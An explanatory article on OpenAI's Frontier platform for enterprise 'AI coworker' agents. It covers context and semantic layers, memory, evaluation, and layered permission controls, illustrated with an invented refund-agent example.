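# OpenAI Frontier, a platform for running AI coworker agents in companies

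## What did OpenAI launch, and what is an AI coworker?

OpenAI Frontier is a platform for large companies to build, deploy and manage AI agents, which are programs that use a language model, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to carry out tasks in other software. OpenAI launched it on February 5, 2026. It markets the agents as "AI coworkers" that a company brings in much as it would a new employee, with an introduction to the business, a set of access rights and regular feedback.

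OpenAI (2026) first opened Frontier to "a limited set of customers", promised broader availability "over the next few months" and asked interested companies to contact their OpenAI team. It did not publish a price. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the wider release and had revealed little about the system.

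An OpenAI spokesperson said in an interview for TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product. It combined existing OpenAI products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and two kits for building agents, with work by forward deployed engineers, OpenAI staff who work inside a customer's organisation. Those engineers would probably have to custom-build much of the integration. By that description, a company that signed up in February was buying something closer to a joint engineering project than finished software.

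SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026) described a chat box in Frontier similar to ChatGPT's. A worker types what an agent should do and how, then connects the agent to the applications it will use. Administrators get a dashboard with figures such as the number of support tickets an agent has processed and its success rate.

### Chatbot, agent, AI coworker

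OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, defines an agent as a system that is connected to other systems and takes action for the user, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is stricter and requires the language model to control the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps that leads to the goal. A program fails this test if it uses a model only to judge whether a customer's message sounds angry and then files the message by a fixed rule.

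In the same guide, OpenAI describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions. A tool is a function that lets the agent read data from another program or change something in it. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step. This loop stops when the model produces a final answer, an error occurs or the agent reaches a limit on the number of turns. An agent that gets stuck can hand the task back to a person.

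Suppose a customer of an office-supplies firm emails to say that she has moved and her last invoice went to her old address. The firm keeps her address in its customer relationship management (CRM) database and her invoice in its billing software. Each is a system of record, meaning the software that holds the company's authoritative data on a subject. If a clerk's spreadsheet lists a different address from the CRM, the firm uses the one in the CRM. The clerk who handles the email needs a login for both systems. The firm's identity and access management (IAM) systems control what each person or program can open or change. They might let this clerk correct an address but not cancel an invoice.

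A chatbot can draft a reply for the clerk, who still has to open both systems and make the changes. An agent with the right tools can find the customer's record, correct the address, issue a new invoice through the billing software and send the reply. But someone started the agent for that one task, and it may well be using the clerk's login.

An AI coworker, as OpenAI uses the term, would handle address and invoice queries as its standing job. It would have its own identity, so the firm's logs would show that the agent, not the clerk, changed the address. It would draw on the same company information as the firm's other agents and keep memories of earlier cases. According to OpenAI's product page, the same identity and access management covers employees and AI coworkers. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes a similar AI coworker, which settles a customer's issue by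 pulling context from the CRM, checking policies and filing the update, and turns to a person only when needed.

The distinction between an agent and an AI coworker is much less clear than the one between a chatbot and an agent. OpenAI's launch post switched freely between the two terms and gave no formal definition. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy 'AI Coworkers'* (2026) treats the phrase simply as OpenAI's name for agents. OpenAI also did not describe a special model for AI coworkers. It is probably most useful to think of an AI coworker as an ordinary agent that has been given an identity, permissions, shared company information and a lasting role.

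### The opportunity gap

OpenAI presented Frontier as the answer to what it called the "opportunity gap" between what models can do and what companies manage to deploy. It said that agents already do valuable work at some businesses but most others lag behind, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run". A large company's data and controls are scattered across several clouds, data platforms and applications. Departments add agents one at a time, and each agent has access to only part of the company's information. A new agent can then add complexity because it lacks the context to do its job well.

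At the office-supplies firm, this would be a sales agent that has access to the CRM but not the billing software. It corrects the customer's address and tells her the problem is fixed, but the invoices keep going to her old address. A better model would not help much, because the information the agent lacks is in a system it cannot open.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, drew on her experience as head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where she had assessed hundreds of software vendors and spent months integrating the tools her teams chose. Because the tools did not communicate, the result was "silos upon silos". Goldman (2026) reported the remark from a media briefing in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises to power apps*. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told reporters that most companies still lacked a simple way to use agents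 "without the need to rework everything", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. OpenAI also calls the gap "capability overhang", a term the spokesperson used with TechTarget at the launch and Dresser (2026) used again in April in *The next phase of enterprise AI*.

The part of OpenAI's diagnosis about scattered data is easy to believe, because an agent can only work with what its tools can reach. OpenAI also conceded that technology was only part of the problem and that companies' teams were still learning how to take agents past early pilots. That is why it sends engineers along with the software.

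The claim that model intelligence was not the obstacle deserves more suspicion, because it suits a company that sells the models. The only evidence in the launch post is that 75% of enterprise workers said AI had helped them do tasks they could not do before, along with results from customers that OpenAI did not name. Supporting the claim would require comparing companies whose agents share context with companies whose agents do not, and the post does not do this.

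OpenAI's own test results also complicate the claim. In March 2025, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* reported that its computer-using model succeeded on 38.1% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, against 72.4% for people, and recommended human oversight. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Frontier, scored 64.7% on OSWorld, according to SiliconANGLE. The two runs may not be strictly comparable, but this is a large gain in eleven months and supports OpenAI's argument. The newer model still failed about one task in three, and access to a company's CRM would not by itself have fixed that. This objection is weaker in December 2026 than it was in February, because OpenAI now points developers to a much later model, GPT-6 Astra.

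### The comparison with hiring

OpenAI says it began designing Frontier by looking at how companies "already scale people". Companies onboard new employees, teach them institutional knowledge (the mostly unwritten understanding of how the company runs and what its jargon means), let them learn on the job, give them feedback, and grant them access only to the systems their work requires. OpenAI concluded that "AI coworkers need the same things" and built the platform's main parts to match. Frontier gives agents shared business context as onboarding, an environment with a computer and tools to work in, evaluation as feedback, and an identity with permissions that set what they can access.

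As a checklist this is sensible. Many companies would never give a new clerk a login without explaining the business and assigning a supervisor, and the comparison makes it obvious that an agent treated that way will do poorly. *Management for Agents* also found the idea of a human-resources system for agents reasonable, though still in its infancy. It argued that once several departments run agents, some will duplicate each other's functions or work against each other, and managers need one place where they can see this happening.

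The coworker comparison fails if taken literally, though, because a firm can copy an agent but not a person. An agent is a model with instructions and tools, so the firm can run one instance or a thousand from the same set-up. This helps when there is a lot of work, but it also means that a wrong instruction affects every copy at once. In a human team, the same instruction might mislead one person until a colleague noticed. Managing copies is therefore a different job from managing people, who have different habits and blind spots.

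AI coworkers also learn differently from people. OpenAI wrote that they "build memories", turning past interactions into useful context. The wording suggests that the model receives stored information with later tasks, rather than being lastingly changed as a person is by experience. OpenAI did not explain this at the launch.

An agent also has no legal standing, so nobody can sue it, fine it or hold it to an employment contract. If the agent at the office-supplies firm promises the customer a refund she is not due, any dispute is between her and the firm. In its tutorial, OpenAI warns developers about a similar case, in which a car company's model tells customers that they can buy a car for $1 and that the offer is binding. The word "coworker" can obscure this, because a human coworker carries some of the blame for a bad decision. An AI coworker always has a company behind it, and usually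 a particular person, who gave it the job and the access.

### The first customers

OpenAI named nine companies at the launch. It said HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were "among the first to adopt Frontier", and it gave the Spanish bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile as examples of "dozens of existing customers" that had "already piloted Frontier's approach". Those pilots could have run on OpenAI's older tools rather than on Frontier itself. Axios went further than OpenAI, reporting that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier, and so did *Management for Agents*, which said Cisco and T-Mobile were using the system itself in pilot projects.

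At launch, OpenAI's work with the six adopters was just beginning. TechTarget reported that OpenAI aimed to work with them to match the outcomes in the launch post, such as more than $1 billion in additional revenue at a large energy producer. Those outcomes therefore came from earlier work with other customers.

State Farm, an insurer, was the only one of the six companies with a statement in the post. Joe Park, its chief digital information officer, spoke of giving "thousands of State Farm agents and employees better tools". The agents he meant are people who sell insurance, so he was describing help for human staff. He did not mention AI coworkers with jobs of their own. In a note two months later, Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as companies that Frontier was helping to build and manage agents, but mentioned Thermo Fisher only as a growing OpenAI customer. She did not mention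 HP or Intuit, though this does not prove that they had stopped using Frontier.

### What OpenAI already sold, and what Frontier added

Businesses had already been buying from OpenAI for some years. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) announced a version of the chatbot with stronger security and privacy, as a step towards "an AI assistant for work". By February 2026 the company had sold more than 6 million seats, according to TechTarget. Developers could also use the models through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to a model and get the results back.

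In March 2025, OpenAI released two tools for building agents. The Responses API lets a model search the web, search files and operate a computer, and the Agents SDK is an open-source library that coordinates agents, passes tasks between them and records what they did. In October, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced a visual canvas for designing agents, more ways to test them, and a registry where administrators manage how data and tools connect across OpenAI's products. OpenAI withdrew the canvas and its Evals testing product on November 30, 2026, and now sends users to the Agents SDK or to the shared team agents described in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

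A firm with capable programmers could have built the address-and-invoice agent in 2025. But to run ten agents, it would have had to work out largely for itself how they would share information, whose login each would use, and who would check their work. Frontier added a common way to manage all of a company's agents, including those from other vendors. Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI unveils AI agent service as part of push to attract businesses*, reported that Simo described it as an "intelligence layer" that would make it easier for companies to turn on agents. Microsoft had released a similar platform, Agent 365, a few months earlier. *Management for Agents* judged that Microsoft's product concentrated more on security and governance, while Frontier offered more for building, evaluating and improving agents.

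Goldman saw Frontier as a change of philosophy. In 2023 OpenAI pitched companies on empowering human employees, and with Frontier it was offering agents that log into applications and carry out tasks "without much human hand-holding". Simo emphasized humans and AI collaborating on one platform. OpenAI's launch post supports both descriptions. It describes AI coworkers that partner with people wherever work happens, and a few paragraphs later it mentions teams that "hire" them for "many of the tasks people already do on a computer".

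## How does a Frontier agent get its context, do its work and improve?

The architecture diagram in OpenAI's launch post is still the most complete public picture of Frontier. The top of the diagram shows where people and agents meet: ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's web browser Atlas, and the business applications a company already uses. The next row shows the agents, which can come from the company, OpenAI or another vendor. The three layers below the agents are evaluation and optimization, agent execution, and business context. TechRadar's *OpenAI signs up the world's biggest consultancy firms* noted that Frontier itself covers only these three layers.

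This arrangement is meant to let agents and interfaces change while the layers underneath stay the same. One employee could ask for a sales figure in ChatGPT and another in the CRM, and both answers should be based on the same data.

The diagram does not show how a request travels through the layers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* reported that details "remain scarce" weeks after the launch. OpenAI has written much more about a data agent that its own employees use and about Presence, a product for customer-service and internal agents. Neither is Frontier, but these related systems are the best available guide to how OpenAI builds such agents.

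### Business context and the semantic layer

According to OpenAI, Frontier connects data warehouses (databases that gather a company's records for analysis), CRM systems, ticketing tools (which track requests from customers or staff) and internal applications. OpenAI also said companies can use their data "where it lives", so Frontier probably does not require them to move everything into a new database, though it may still copy some data to make it searchable. Fortune (2026) reported that employees can work on the same platform as the agents, with the same data and tools.

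Even when the systems are connected, agents can interpret the data differently. Suppose a manager at the office-supplies firm asks two agents how many active customers the firm has. The sales agent counts everyone who has ordered in the past 90 days and reports 4,100. The billing agent counts every open account and reports 9,600. Both agents counted accurate records correctly, but the manager's figure for revenue per customer will be more than twice as high if she uses the sales agent's number.

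A semantic layer is a shared description of what a company's data mean and how they relate. Its entry for "active customer" might contain the 90-day rule, the table that holds the orders, the field that links an order to a customer, and a note to leave out the firm's test accounts. Both agents would look up this entry and get the same number. The layer would also record that a customer number in the CRM and an account number in the billing software belong to the same person.

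A smarter model cannot work all of this out for itself. OpenAI's *How V7 gives AI agents institutional memory* (2026), a profile of a startup that turns company files into context for agents, says models "don't automatically understand" the business behind a task. Its examples are identifying the current fund report and recognizing the same entity under different names in three systems. Even with V7's context, GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to about one in nine of the startup's hardest queries (89% accuracy).

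Some of the missing information also depends on choices that someone at the company has to make. An agent can't find out by reading whether "active" should mean 90 days or a year, and the sales and finance departments may each have good reasons for their own definition.

### What OpenAI has not explained about the layer

OpenAI wrote that Frontier "becomes a semantic layer for the enterprise". It did not explain who writes the definitions, how often the layer updates, which record Frontier uses when two systems conflict, or how an employee corrects a mistake. OpenAI's internal data agent shows one possible set of answers.

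That agent answers questions about 70,000 datasets. OpenAI's data has the active-customer problem too. In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) quoted a colleague who spent "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, because some included logged-out users and others did not.

The agent starts with the names and types of the columns in each table, records of which tables feed into others, and past queries, which show the tables people usually combine. Experts add written descriptions and warnings. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then reads the code that produces each table, because it often contains assumptions that aren't visible in the table itself. For instance, the code might show that a table covers only first-party ChatGPT traffic.

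The agent can also search Slack messages and internal documents. When an employee asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dropped in December, the agent traced the drop to a logging fault that had caused OpenAI to undercount use since November 13, 2025. An agent with access only to the usage table would have reported a fall in use and might have invented a reason for it.

Every day, a program combines the table information, expert notes and findings from the code. It converts them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question comes in, the agent uses the embeddings to find the most relevant entries and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If an entry is missing or out of date, the agent queries the data warehouse directly.

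Frontier probably uses some form of retrieval too, because no model can read all of a large company's data for every request. But OpenAI's internal tool had advantages that many customers lack. Its builders could read the code behind their tables, while a company that rents its billing software usually can't. They also had experts to write the descriptions. Consultants do part of this work for Frontier's customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Accenture and Capgemini would handle data architecture and the "messy business" of connecting Frontier to existing systems.

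OpenAI's later products raise doubts about how finished the semantic layer was. In September 2026 it released the Data agent, based on the internal tool, in ChatGPT Work, its agent product for office tasks. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) explains that the Data agent takes business terms and metric definitions from sources the customer already has, including semantic layers in products such as dbt and Snowflake. At OpenAI, the data team had to write shared definitions before other employees could rely on the agent. In *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, Kerner (2026) asked whether the agent builds its own lasting context layer. Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI, said it combines existing contexts instead.

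In November, *OpenAI Is Building 'Athena' to Stop Its Agents Guessing at Business Numbers* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was developing a platform to define terms such as "revenue" and "active customers" once for all its agents. At least one customer had reportedly complained that the Data agent was not accurate enough for wider use. The account is second-hand, and engineers may have built semantic layers for individual Frontier customers. But if OpenAI had owned a general-purpose semantic layer since February, the Data agent would have been an obvious place to use it.

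### How an agent does its work

A worker describes a job in Frontier's chat box and connects the agent to applications. The worker can then add skills, which SiliconANGLE described as user-created extensions that help an agent with multistep tasks. For example, a skill might contain scripts for setting up a group of servers, so that the agent does not have to write them each time.

OpenAI has not published how Frontier turns the description into a finished agent. For its workspace agents, the shared team agents in ChatGPT, OpenAI said that ChatGPT turns the description into steps, connects the right tools, adds skills and tests the result. Frontier's chat box may well work similarly.

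The agent execution layer gives a running agent an environment where it can work with files, run code and use tools. Suppose the office-supplies firm wants to find duplicate payments among 40,000 invoices. The model can write a short program to compare the invoices, run it in that environment, and read only the dozen matches. Having the model read every invoice would be slower and more expensive, and it would probably miss some duplicates.

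A good agent also changes its plan when a step fails. OpenAI tested its internal data agent by asking which pairs of pickup and drop-off ZIP codes for New York taxi trips have the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times. The agent looked for suitable data, inspected the columns and planned to compare the median trip with one slower than 95% of the others. It then wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language. If a query returns no rows, the agent looks for a faulty filter or a bad link between tables and tries again.

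Xu and colleagues learned two lessons from building it that probably also apply to Frontier. They first gave the agent their full set of tools, but overlapping tools confused it, so they removed some and merged others. They also found that very detailed instructions made the results worse, because questions that looked alike differed in ways the instructions did not allow for. Describing the goal and letting the model choose how to reach it worked better. A company could therefore make its agent worse by connecting it to every application the company owns and scripting each step.

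OpenAI adds on its current product page that agents work "together in parallel" on complex tasks. It does not explain how they divide a job or what stops two of them from changing the same customer's record at once.

The agents can run in "local environments", in the company's own cloud or on servers that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI did not say whether "local" means an employee's laptop, a server in the company's building or both. The choice affects where files are stored and where code runs. An agent in the company's cloud could process a payroll file there and send the model only the lines that need interpreting. The model probably runs elsewhere, since OpenAI promised fast access to its models as a separate feature. If so, even a local agent would send some information outside the company. Dresser also mentioned a runtime, under development with Amazon Web Services, that lets agents keep context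 and remember earlier work.

### Memory

OpenAI said that Frontier's agents "build memories", which *Management for Agents* took to imply that an agent recalls successful responses to earlier prompts and so improves automatically. OpenAI's internal data agent instead asks whether to save a lesson when an employee corrects it or when it discovers something useful during a conversation. The employee can keep a memory personal or make it global, and can edit it later.

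In one case, the agent did not know how to select the data from a particular experiment. It needed to look for an exact string of text, but the string was not in the table descriptions, so the agent used approximate matches instead. A saved memory fixed this.

Xu and colleagues also showed the agent working on the same question with and without memory. Without memory, it was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, which identified the tables to use, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. The developers chose this single example, so it cannot establish a typical saving, but it shows how memory helps by letting the agent skip a search that it or a colleague has already done.

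It is unclear whether Frontier agents share memories. The launch post mentioned memories as part of agent execution, while the product page now describes the business context layer as building "durable institutional memory". These could be the same memory store or two separate ones. If each agent keeps its own memories, an employee may have to correct five agents separately for the same mistake. If all agents share them, one bad correction could mislead all five. To address this, OpenAI's internal tool separates personal from global memories and asks before it saves. OpenAI has not said who can approve, edit or delete a Frontier agent's memories.

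### How scores become changes

Frontier also scores agents' work. An illustration in *Management for Agents* shows task ratings and a typed approval note beside a "Submit" button, which suggests people can grade individual tasks. The article inferred from OpenAI's promotional images that a company can also measure an agent's accuracy against known correct answers, or have a language model grade qualities like politeness. SiliconANGLE described audit logs that could score a support conversation for politeness and accuracy.

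Keeping these scores separate is useful because an agent can be polite while giving a customer the wrong refund. Accuracy is also harder to measure, since somebody has to establish the right answer first. For OpenAI's internal data agent, employees wrote a set of questions, each with a "golden" SQL query known to produce the correct result. The test system gives the agent a question, runs the query the agent writes, and compares both the query and its result with the golden version. A model then assigns a score and explains it, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. These tests run continuously during development. In a talk about the tool, Xu described evaluations as a way to make sure the model does not get worse at something it used to do well.

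An agent improves only when a person or program acts on its evaluation results. For Frontier, OpenAI wrote only that evaluation makes clear what is working, "so good behaviors improve over time". It described how results lead to changes when it introduced Presence in July (OpenAI, 2026). Records of live conversations and cases that the agent passed to people show where it struggles. Codex investigates and proposes an update. The customer's team tests the update against the version already in use and, if satisfied, approves a gradual release. OpenAI promises on Presence's product page that a person will approve every change, and adds on a help page that customers may be able to roll back to an earlier version.

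OpenAI used this process on its own English-language phone support line and reported that handoffs to human staff fell by 15 percentage points in ten days. This suggests that the loop can change an agent's behavior substantially and quickly. But the drop is an improvement only if the agent resolved the extra cases correctly. Handoffs would also fall if the agent passed on fewer difficult callers without solving their problems. OpenAI said the line met or exceeded its quality benchmarks for human support within weeks, but it did not publish the scores.

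Changing an agent's instructions or memories doesn't require retraining the model. A model's behavior depends partly on its weights, the numbers set during training, and partly on the information it receives with each request. These changes affect only that information. A company can make them in minutes, limit them to one agent and undo them if they go wrong. Retraining changes the weights, which takes far more work and can affect every task that uses the retrained model.

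OpenAI has confirmed that Frontier agents' memories become context for later work. It has not confirmed that a customer's ratings retrain the model or that scores automatically rewrite an agent's instructions, although "optimization" could mean the latter. It has described a slower way to improve models, in which forward deployed engineers tell OpenAI's researchers where current models fall short. The most cautious reading of OpenAI's claim that AI coworkers "learn what good looks like" is that their instructions and stored information improve, while the model stays the same until OpenAI replaces it.

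### A $180 refund, step by step

The following example adds invented details to the customer-service agent that OpenAI sketched in its Frontier Alliances post. On March 30, a customer of the office-supplies firm asks for a refund on a $180 desk chair that arrived with a cracked base. She ordered it on February 24 and received it on March 5. The firm refunds damaged goods within 30 days.

1. **Interface.** The customer's email arrives in the firm's support software, which opens a ticket and starts the refund agent. She never sees ChatGPT or Frontier.

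2. **Agent.** The agent's instructions are to resolve refund requests. It has tools to read customer and order records, issue refunds, update the CRM and pass a ticket to a clerk. Its permissions let it refund up to $200.

3. **Business context.** The ticket contains only an email address. The context layer links this to the customer's CRM record and her billing account, where the agent finds the order and checks that nobody has refunded it already.

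4. **Policy check.** The customer ordered the chair 34 days ago but received it 25 days ago. The firm's shared definition starts the 30 days at delivery, so she qualifies. An agent that counted from the order date would turn her down.

5. **Execution.** The model requests a $180 refund, and the execution environment sends the request to the billing software. After the billing software confirms the payment, the agent updates the CRM, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. If no confirmation arrives, the agent has to check whether the payment went through before it tries again, or the customer could receive $360.

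6. **Escalation.** The agent passes the ticket to a clerk if the delivery date is missing, the photograph shows a different chair or the refund exceeds $200. It includes what it has found so far, so that the clerk does not have to start again.

7. **Evaluation.** A supervisor rates the finished case. The firm also tests the agent on 200 old requests for which it knows the right outcome.

The tests should cover how the agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself. Simulations in Presence check separately whether an agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when it should have. An agent that never opened the refund policy could correctly approve this customer's claim by luck, then wrongly approve the next one.

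Suppose nobody had written down when the 30 days begin, and the tests show that the agent wrongly refused 14 of the 200 requests because it counted from the order date. The firm could fix this agent by adding a line to its instructions, but the agent that answers questions on the firm's website might still tell customers the wrong deadline. Putting the rule in the semantic layer would fix both agents if both use it, but a mistake there would also affect both.

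Either way, the firm should rerun all 200 cases before it releases the new version, because a fix that stops the agent refusing valid claims may also make it approve late ones. OpenAI shows such a test for Presence, in a screenshot of simulation results for a new annual refund policy, but has not published an equivalent for Frontier.

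## How are an agent's permissions and boundaries set?

The refund agent in the example above could pay out up to $200 without asking anyone. OpenAI has published very little about where a company would set such a limit in Frontier, or what would enforce it. In four sentences on the subject in its launch post, OpenAI promised that each AI coworker has its own identity, with "explicit permissions and guardrails", and that companies can therefore use agents in sensitive and regulated environments. On its current product page, OpenAI says companies can limit an agent's access "to exactly what each task requires" and audit its actions through monitoring and detailed logs. Companies can also control which employees or groups use each agent, according to *Management for Agents*. TechInformed's launch report and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context,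 and enterprise permissions* repeated OpenAI's claims without explaining how the controls work.

OpenAI's statement that identity and access management covers both employees and AI coworkers could mean that Frontier connects to the identity software a company already runs. An administrator could then disable the refund agent in the same directory that lists the clerks. It could also mean that Frontier keeps its own directory, which the company would have to keep consistent with its existing one. Okta, which sells identity software, argued that a platform like Frontier may manage permissions within its own ecosystem, but agents also work in HR systems and cloud infrastructure outside it. Okta has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound, because the office-supplies firm's billing software has its own accounts and applies its own rules regardless of Frontier's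 settings.

### What the security standards cover

OpenAI describes Frontier as "aligned with" SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, and CSA STAR. SOC 2 Type II is an independent auditor's report on whether a service provider's controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organization manages information security. The other three ISO standards extend this to cloud services (27017), personal data in public clouds (27018) and privacy management (27701). CSA STAR is a public register in which cloud providers post self-assessments or the results of outside audits.

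OpenAI's wording, "aligned with", is a weaker claim than "certified". The Decoder went further and reported that Frontier "holds" the certifications. OpenAI also writes that Frontier shares a security and compliance foundation with its other business products, so the audits may cover that foundation and not Frontier itself. A careful buyer would ask for the audit reports and check which products they include.

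Even a full set of certificates would mostly cover how OpenAI runs its service, such as how it controls its staff's access to customer data and responds to a breach. An auditor who checks this does not check whether the model applies the refund policy correctly, or whether the office-supplies firm gave its refund agent the right permissions. The firm could use an audited service and still connect the agent with an administrator's login.

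### Whose rights does the agent use?

When the refund agent opens the billing software, it has to use either the account of the person who asked for the work or an account of its own.

OpenAI has not explained whether a Frontier agent has its own permissions or uses those of the person it works for, or whether customers can choose. OpenAI says each AI coworker has its own identity, which suggests a separate account, but the product page also describes agents that "act on your behalf". An agent could appear under its own name in the logs while using a person's permissions.

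OpenAI has published far more detail on permissions for ChatGPT's workspace agents, a related product, than for Frontier, which may work differently. According to the help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the person who builds an agent chooses between two settings for each application. With an "end-user account", everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses one shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run.

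Suppose a sales representative and the finance manager both ask an agent for a list of unpaid invoices. If the agent uses each person's own account, the representative gets her customers' invoices and the manager gets everyone's. Both see only what they could have looked up themselves. But the manager's account can also approve payments to suppliers, which the agent does not need to do to make a list.

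An agent-owned account can have much narrower permissions, such as only reading invoices. But the agent would show the representative and the manager the same list, so the representative could now see every customer's debts. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that lets a less privileged user act with its greater rights. To prevent this, the firm has to control access to the agent as carefully as access to the billing software.

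This is easy to get wrong because people can get access individually, through groups or through the whole workspace, and OpenAI applies the highest level they have. Removing the representative from one group does not end her access if she still has it through another.

The choice also affects who appears responsible. If the agent uses a clerk's account, the billing log shows a refund under her name, even though she may never have looked at it. If the agent has its own account, the refund is correctly logged under the agent's name, but the firm needs another record to find out who started the run.

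The riskiest arrangement is for a builder to connect her personal account and share the agent with colleagues. OpenAI warns that the colleagues may then be able to read data and take actions as her, so an action could be logged under her name even if she had nothing to do with the request. OpenAI recommends using a service account (a login for a program rather than a person) with access only to what the agent needs.

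An agent that looks for duplicate payments at 3 a.m. has no user present to sign in. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in Slack and other "non-interactive" settings generally use shared connections, because Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in. The same reasoning applies to a refund agent that starts whenever an email arrives. A firm could store an employee's login for such runs, but the agent would then act as that employee in her absence, and might stop working when she leaves the company. An AI coworker with an ongoing job therefore more or less needs its own account, which is probably why OpenAI emphasizes agent identity so heavily in Frontier.

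An agent can bypass these limits if its memory carries information from one user to another. A workspace agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and OpenAI says it does not combine the ChatGPT memories with the Slack ones.

### How the controls combine

Several people set the limits on a workspace agent, and they may work in different departments.

A ChatGPT administrator starts with role-based access control, which assigns permissions to job roles instead of to each person. Separate permissions cover using agents, building them, publishing them to colleagues, and publishing them with shared connections. The firm might let all its clerks run the refund agent but allow only two people in operations to build agents.

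The administrator also chooses which applications are available and what agents can do in them. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* divides these actions into "read" and "write". For example, looking up an invoice is a read action and canceling one is a write action. When an application gains new actions, the administrator can accept all of them, only the read actions, or none. Without that setting, an update to the billing connection could give the agent abilities that nobody at the firm had considered.

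The connection to each application has its own limits. Many services set these through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account in another without receiving its password. An OAuth "scope" is a category of access, such as reading invoices but not changing them. OpenAI checks scopes separately from ChatGPT's action settings, so approving a scope does not switch on the matching action. For some actions in Microsoft applications, an administrator of the company's Microsoft system, who may not be the ChatGPT administrator, has to approve access for the whole organization.

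Finally, the builder can add "action constraints", which restrict the details of a request. OpenAI's example is an agent that can email only addresses at one company's domain. Administrators can set similar limits for every agent in the workspace.

An agent can do only what all of these controls permit. In mathematical terms, its effective permission for one application is an intersection, written ∩:

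**effective permission = account's rights in the application ∩ connection's scopes ∩ actions the administrator enabled ∩ constraints on requests**

OpenAI similarly says that the data an agent can access depends on the combination of source-system permissions, app scopes, enabled actions and the authentication mode. The authentication mode determines whose source-system permissions apply. With end-user accounts, the data the agent can access can change when a different person runs it.

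An agent can do only what all four settings allow, so a broad scope does little harm if the account behind it can only read invoices. This can also make failures hard to diagnose, because a single missing permission is enough to stop the agent.

However, the formula applies to each connection separately, so an agent can get anything that any one of its connections allows. If someone in HR has exported the payroll to a spreadsheet on a shared drive, an agent with access to that drive can read salaries without using the payroll system. Constraints on requests do not solve this, because they do not filter the results. In OpenAI's example, a builder can stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but another permitted search may still return a message that contains it.

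### Three requests to the refund agent

Suppose the office-supplies firm gives its refund agent its own account. The account can read invoices and issue refunds in the billing software, the connection's scopes cover both, and the administrator has enabled both actions. A constraint rejects any refund above $200. The firm has not connected the agent to payroll. The table shows which checks three requests would pass.

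| Check | Refund of $180 | Refund of $450 | Read a payroll record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account's rights | Pass | Pass | Fail: no payroll account |
| Connection's scopes | Pass | Pass | Fail: no connection |
| Enabled actions | Pass | Pass | Fail: no payroll actions |
| $200 constraint | Pass | Fail | Not relevant |
| Result | Agent pays | Clerk takes over | No access |

Workspace agents ask for approval before every write action unless the builder chooses "Never ask" or sets a custom rule for particular actions. The $180 refund goes through without human approval only if the builder has changed this default.

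Only the constraint stops the $450 refund, so a single mistake in editing it would let the payment through. If the billing software can cap refunds for each account, the firm should set the same limit there. The firm should also test whether the agent can pay $450 as three refunds of $150. Each is below the $200 limit, so a check that looks at one request at a time would pass them all. To prevent this, the billing software would have to add up the refunds on each order.

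The firm's actual policy is to pay refunds of up to $200 automatically and ask a person about larger ones. This is harder to set up than it looks because OpenAI describes approval settings for particular actions but none that depend on an amount. It is reasonable to guess that a constraint could limit dollar amounts, but OpenAI's examples involve only email recipients and documents. A constraint would also reject a larger refund outright instead of sending it to a supervisor. The firm could build two refund tools, one with a $200 cap that runs without approval and another that always asks for it.

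OpenAI's Presence seems closer to what the firm needs. OpenAI says that each agent gets only the access its job requires, and that the company decides when the agent needs approval and when a person takes over. But OpenAI has not published how a company writes these rules, and it decides the exact features separately for each deployment.

The payroll request fails every relevant check because the agent has its own account. If the agent instead used the account of whoever runs it, the first check would not protect payroll records when the head of HR asked about a refund for office chairs, because her account can open them. They would be protected only because the agent has no connection to payroll. If a colleague later connected it to payroll to answer questions about holiday pay, the agent could read salaries when the head of HR ran it but not when a clerk did.

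### Who approves, and how often?

OpenAI says approval requests for workspace agents go to the "end user", the person running the agent. This lets a clerk stop an agent from doing something she did not intend. It does not give the firm an independent check, because the clerk who asked the agent for a $450 refund can also approve it. If company policy requires a supervisor's approval, the firm needs another control, such as a limit on the clerk's own account in the billing software.

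Asking for approval also makes little sense when nobody is there to answer. OpenAI does not explain on its help page what a scheduled run does when it reaches an action that needs approval. It might wait, fail or skip the step, and the difference matters for a refund agent that works overnight.

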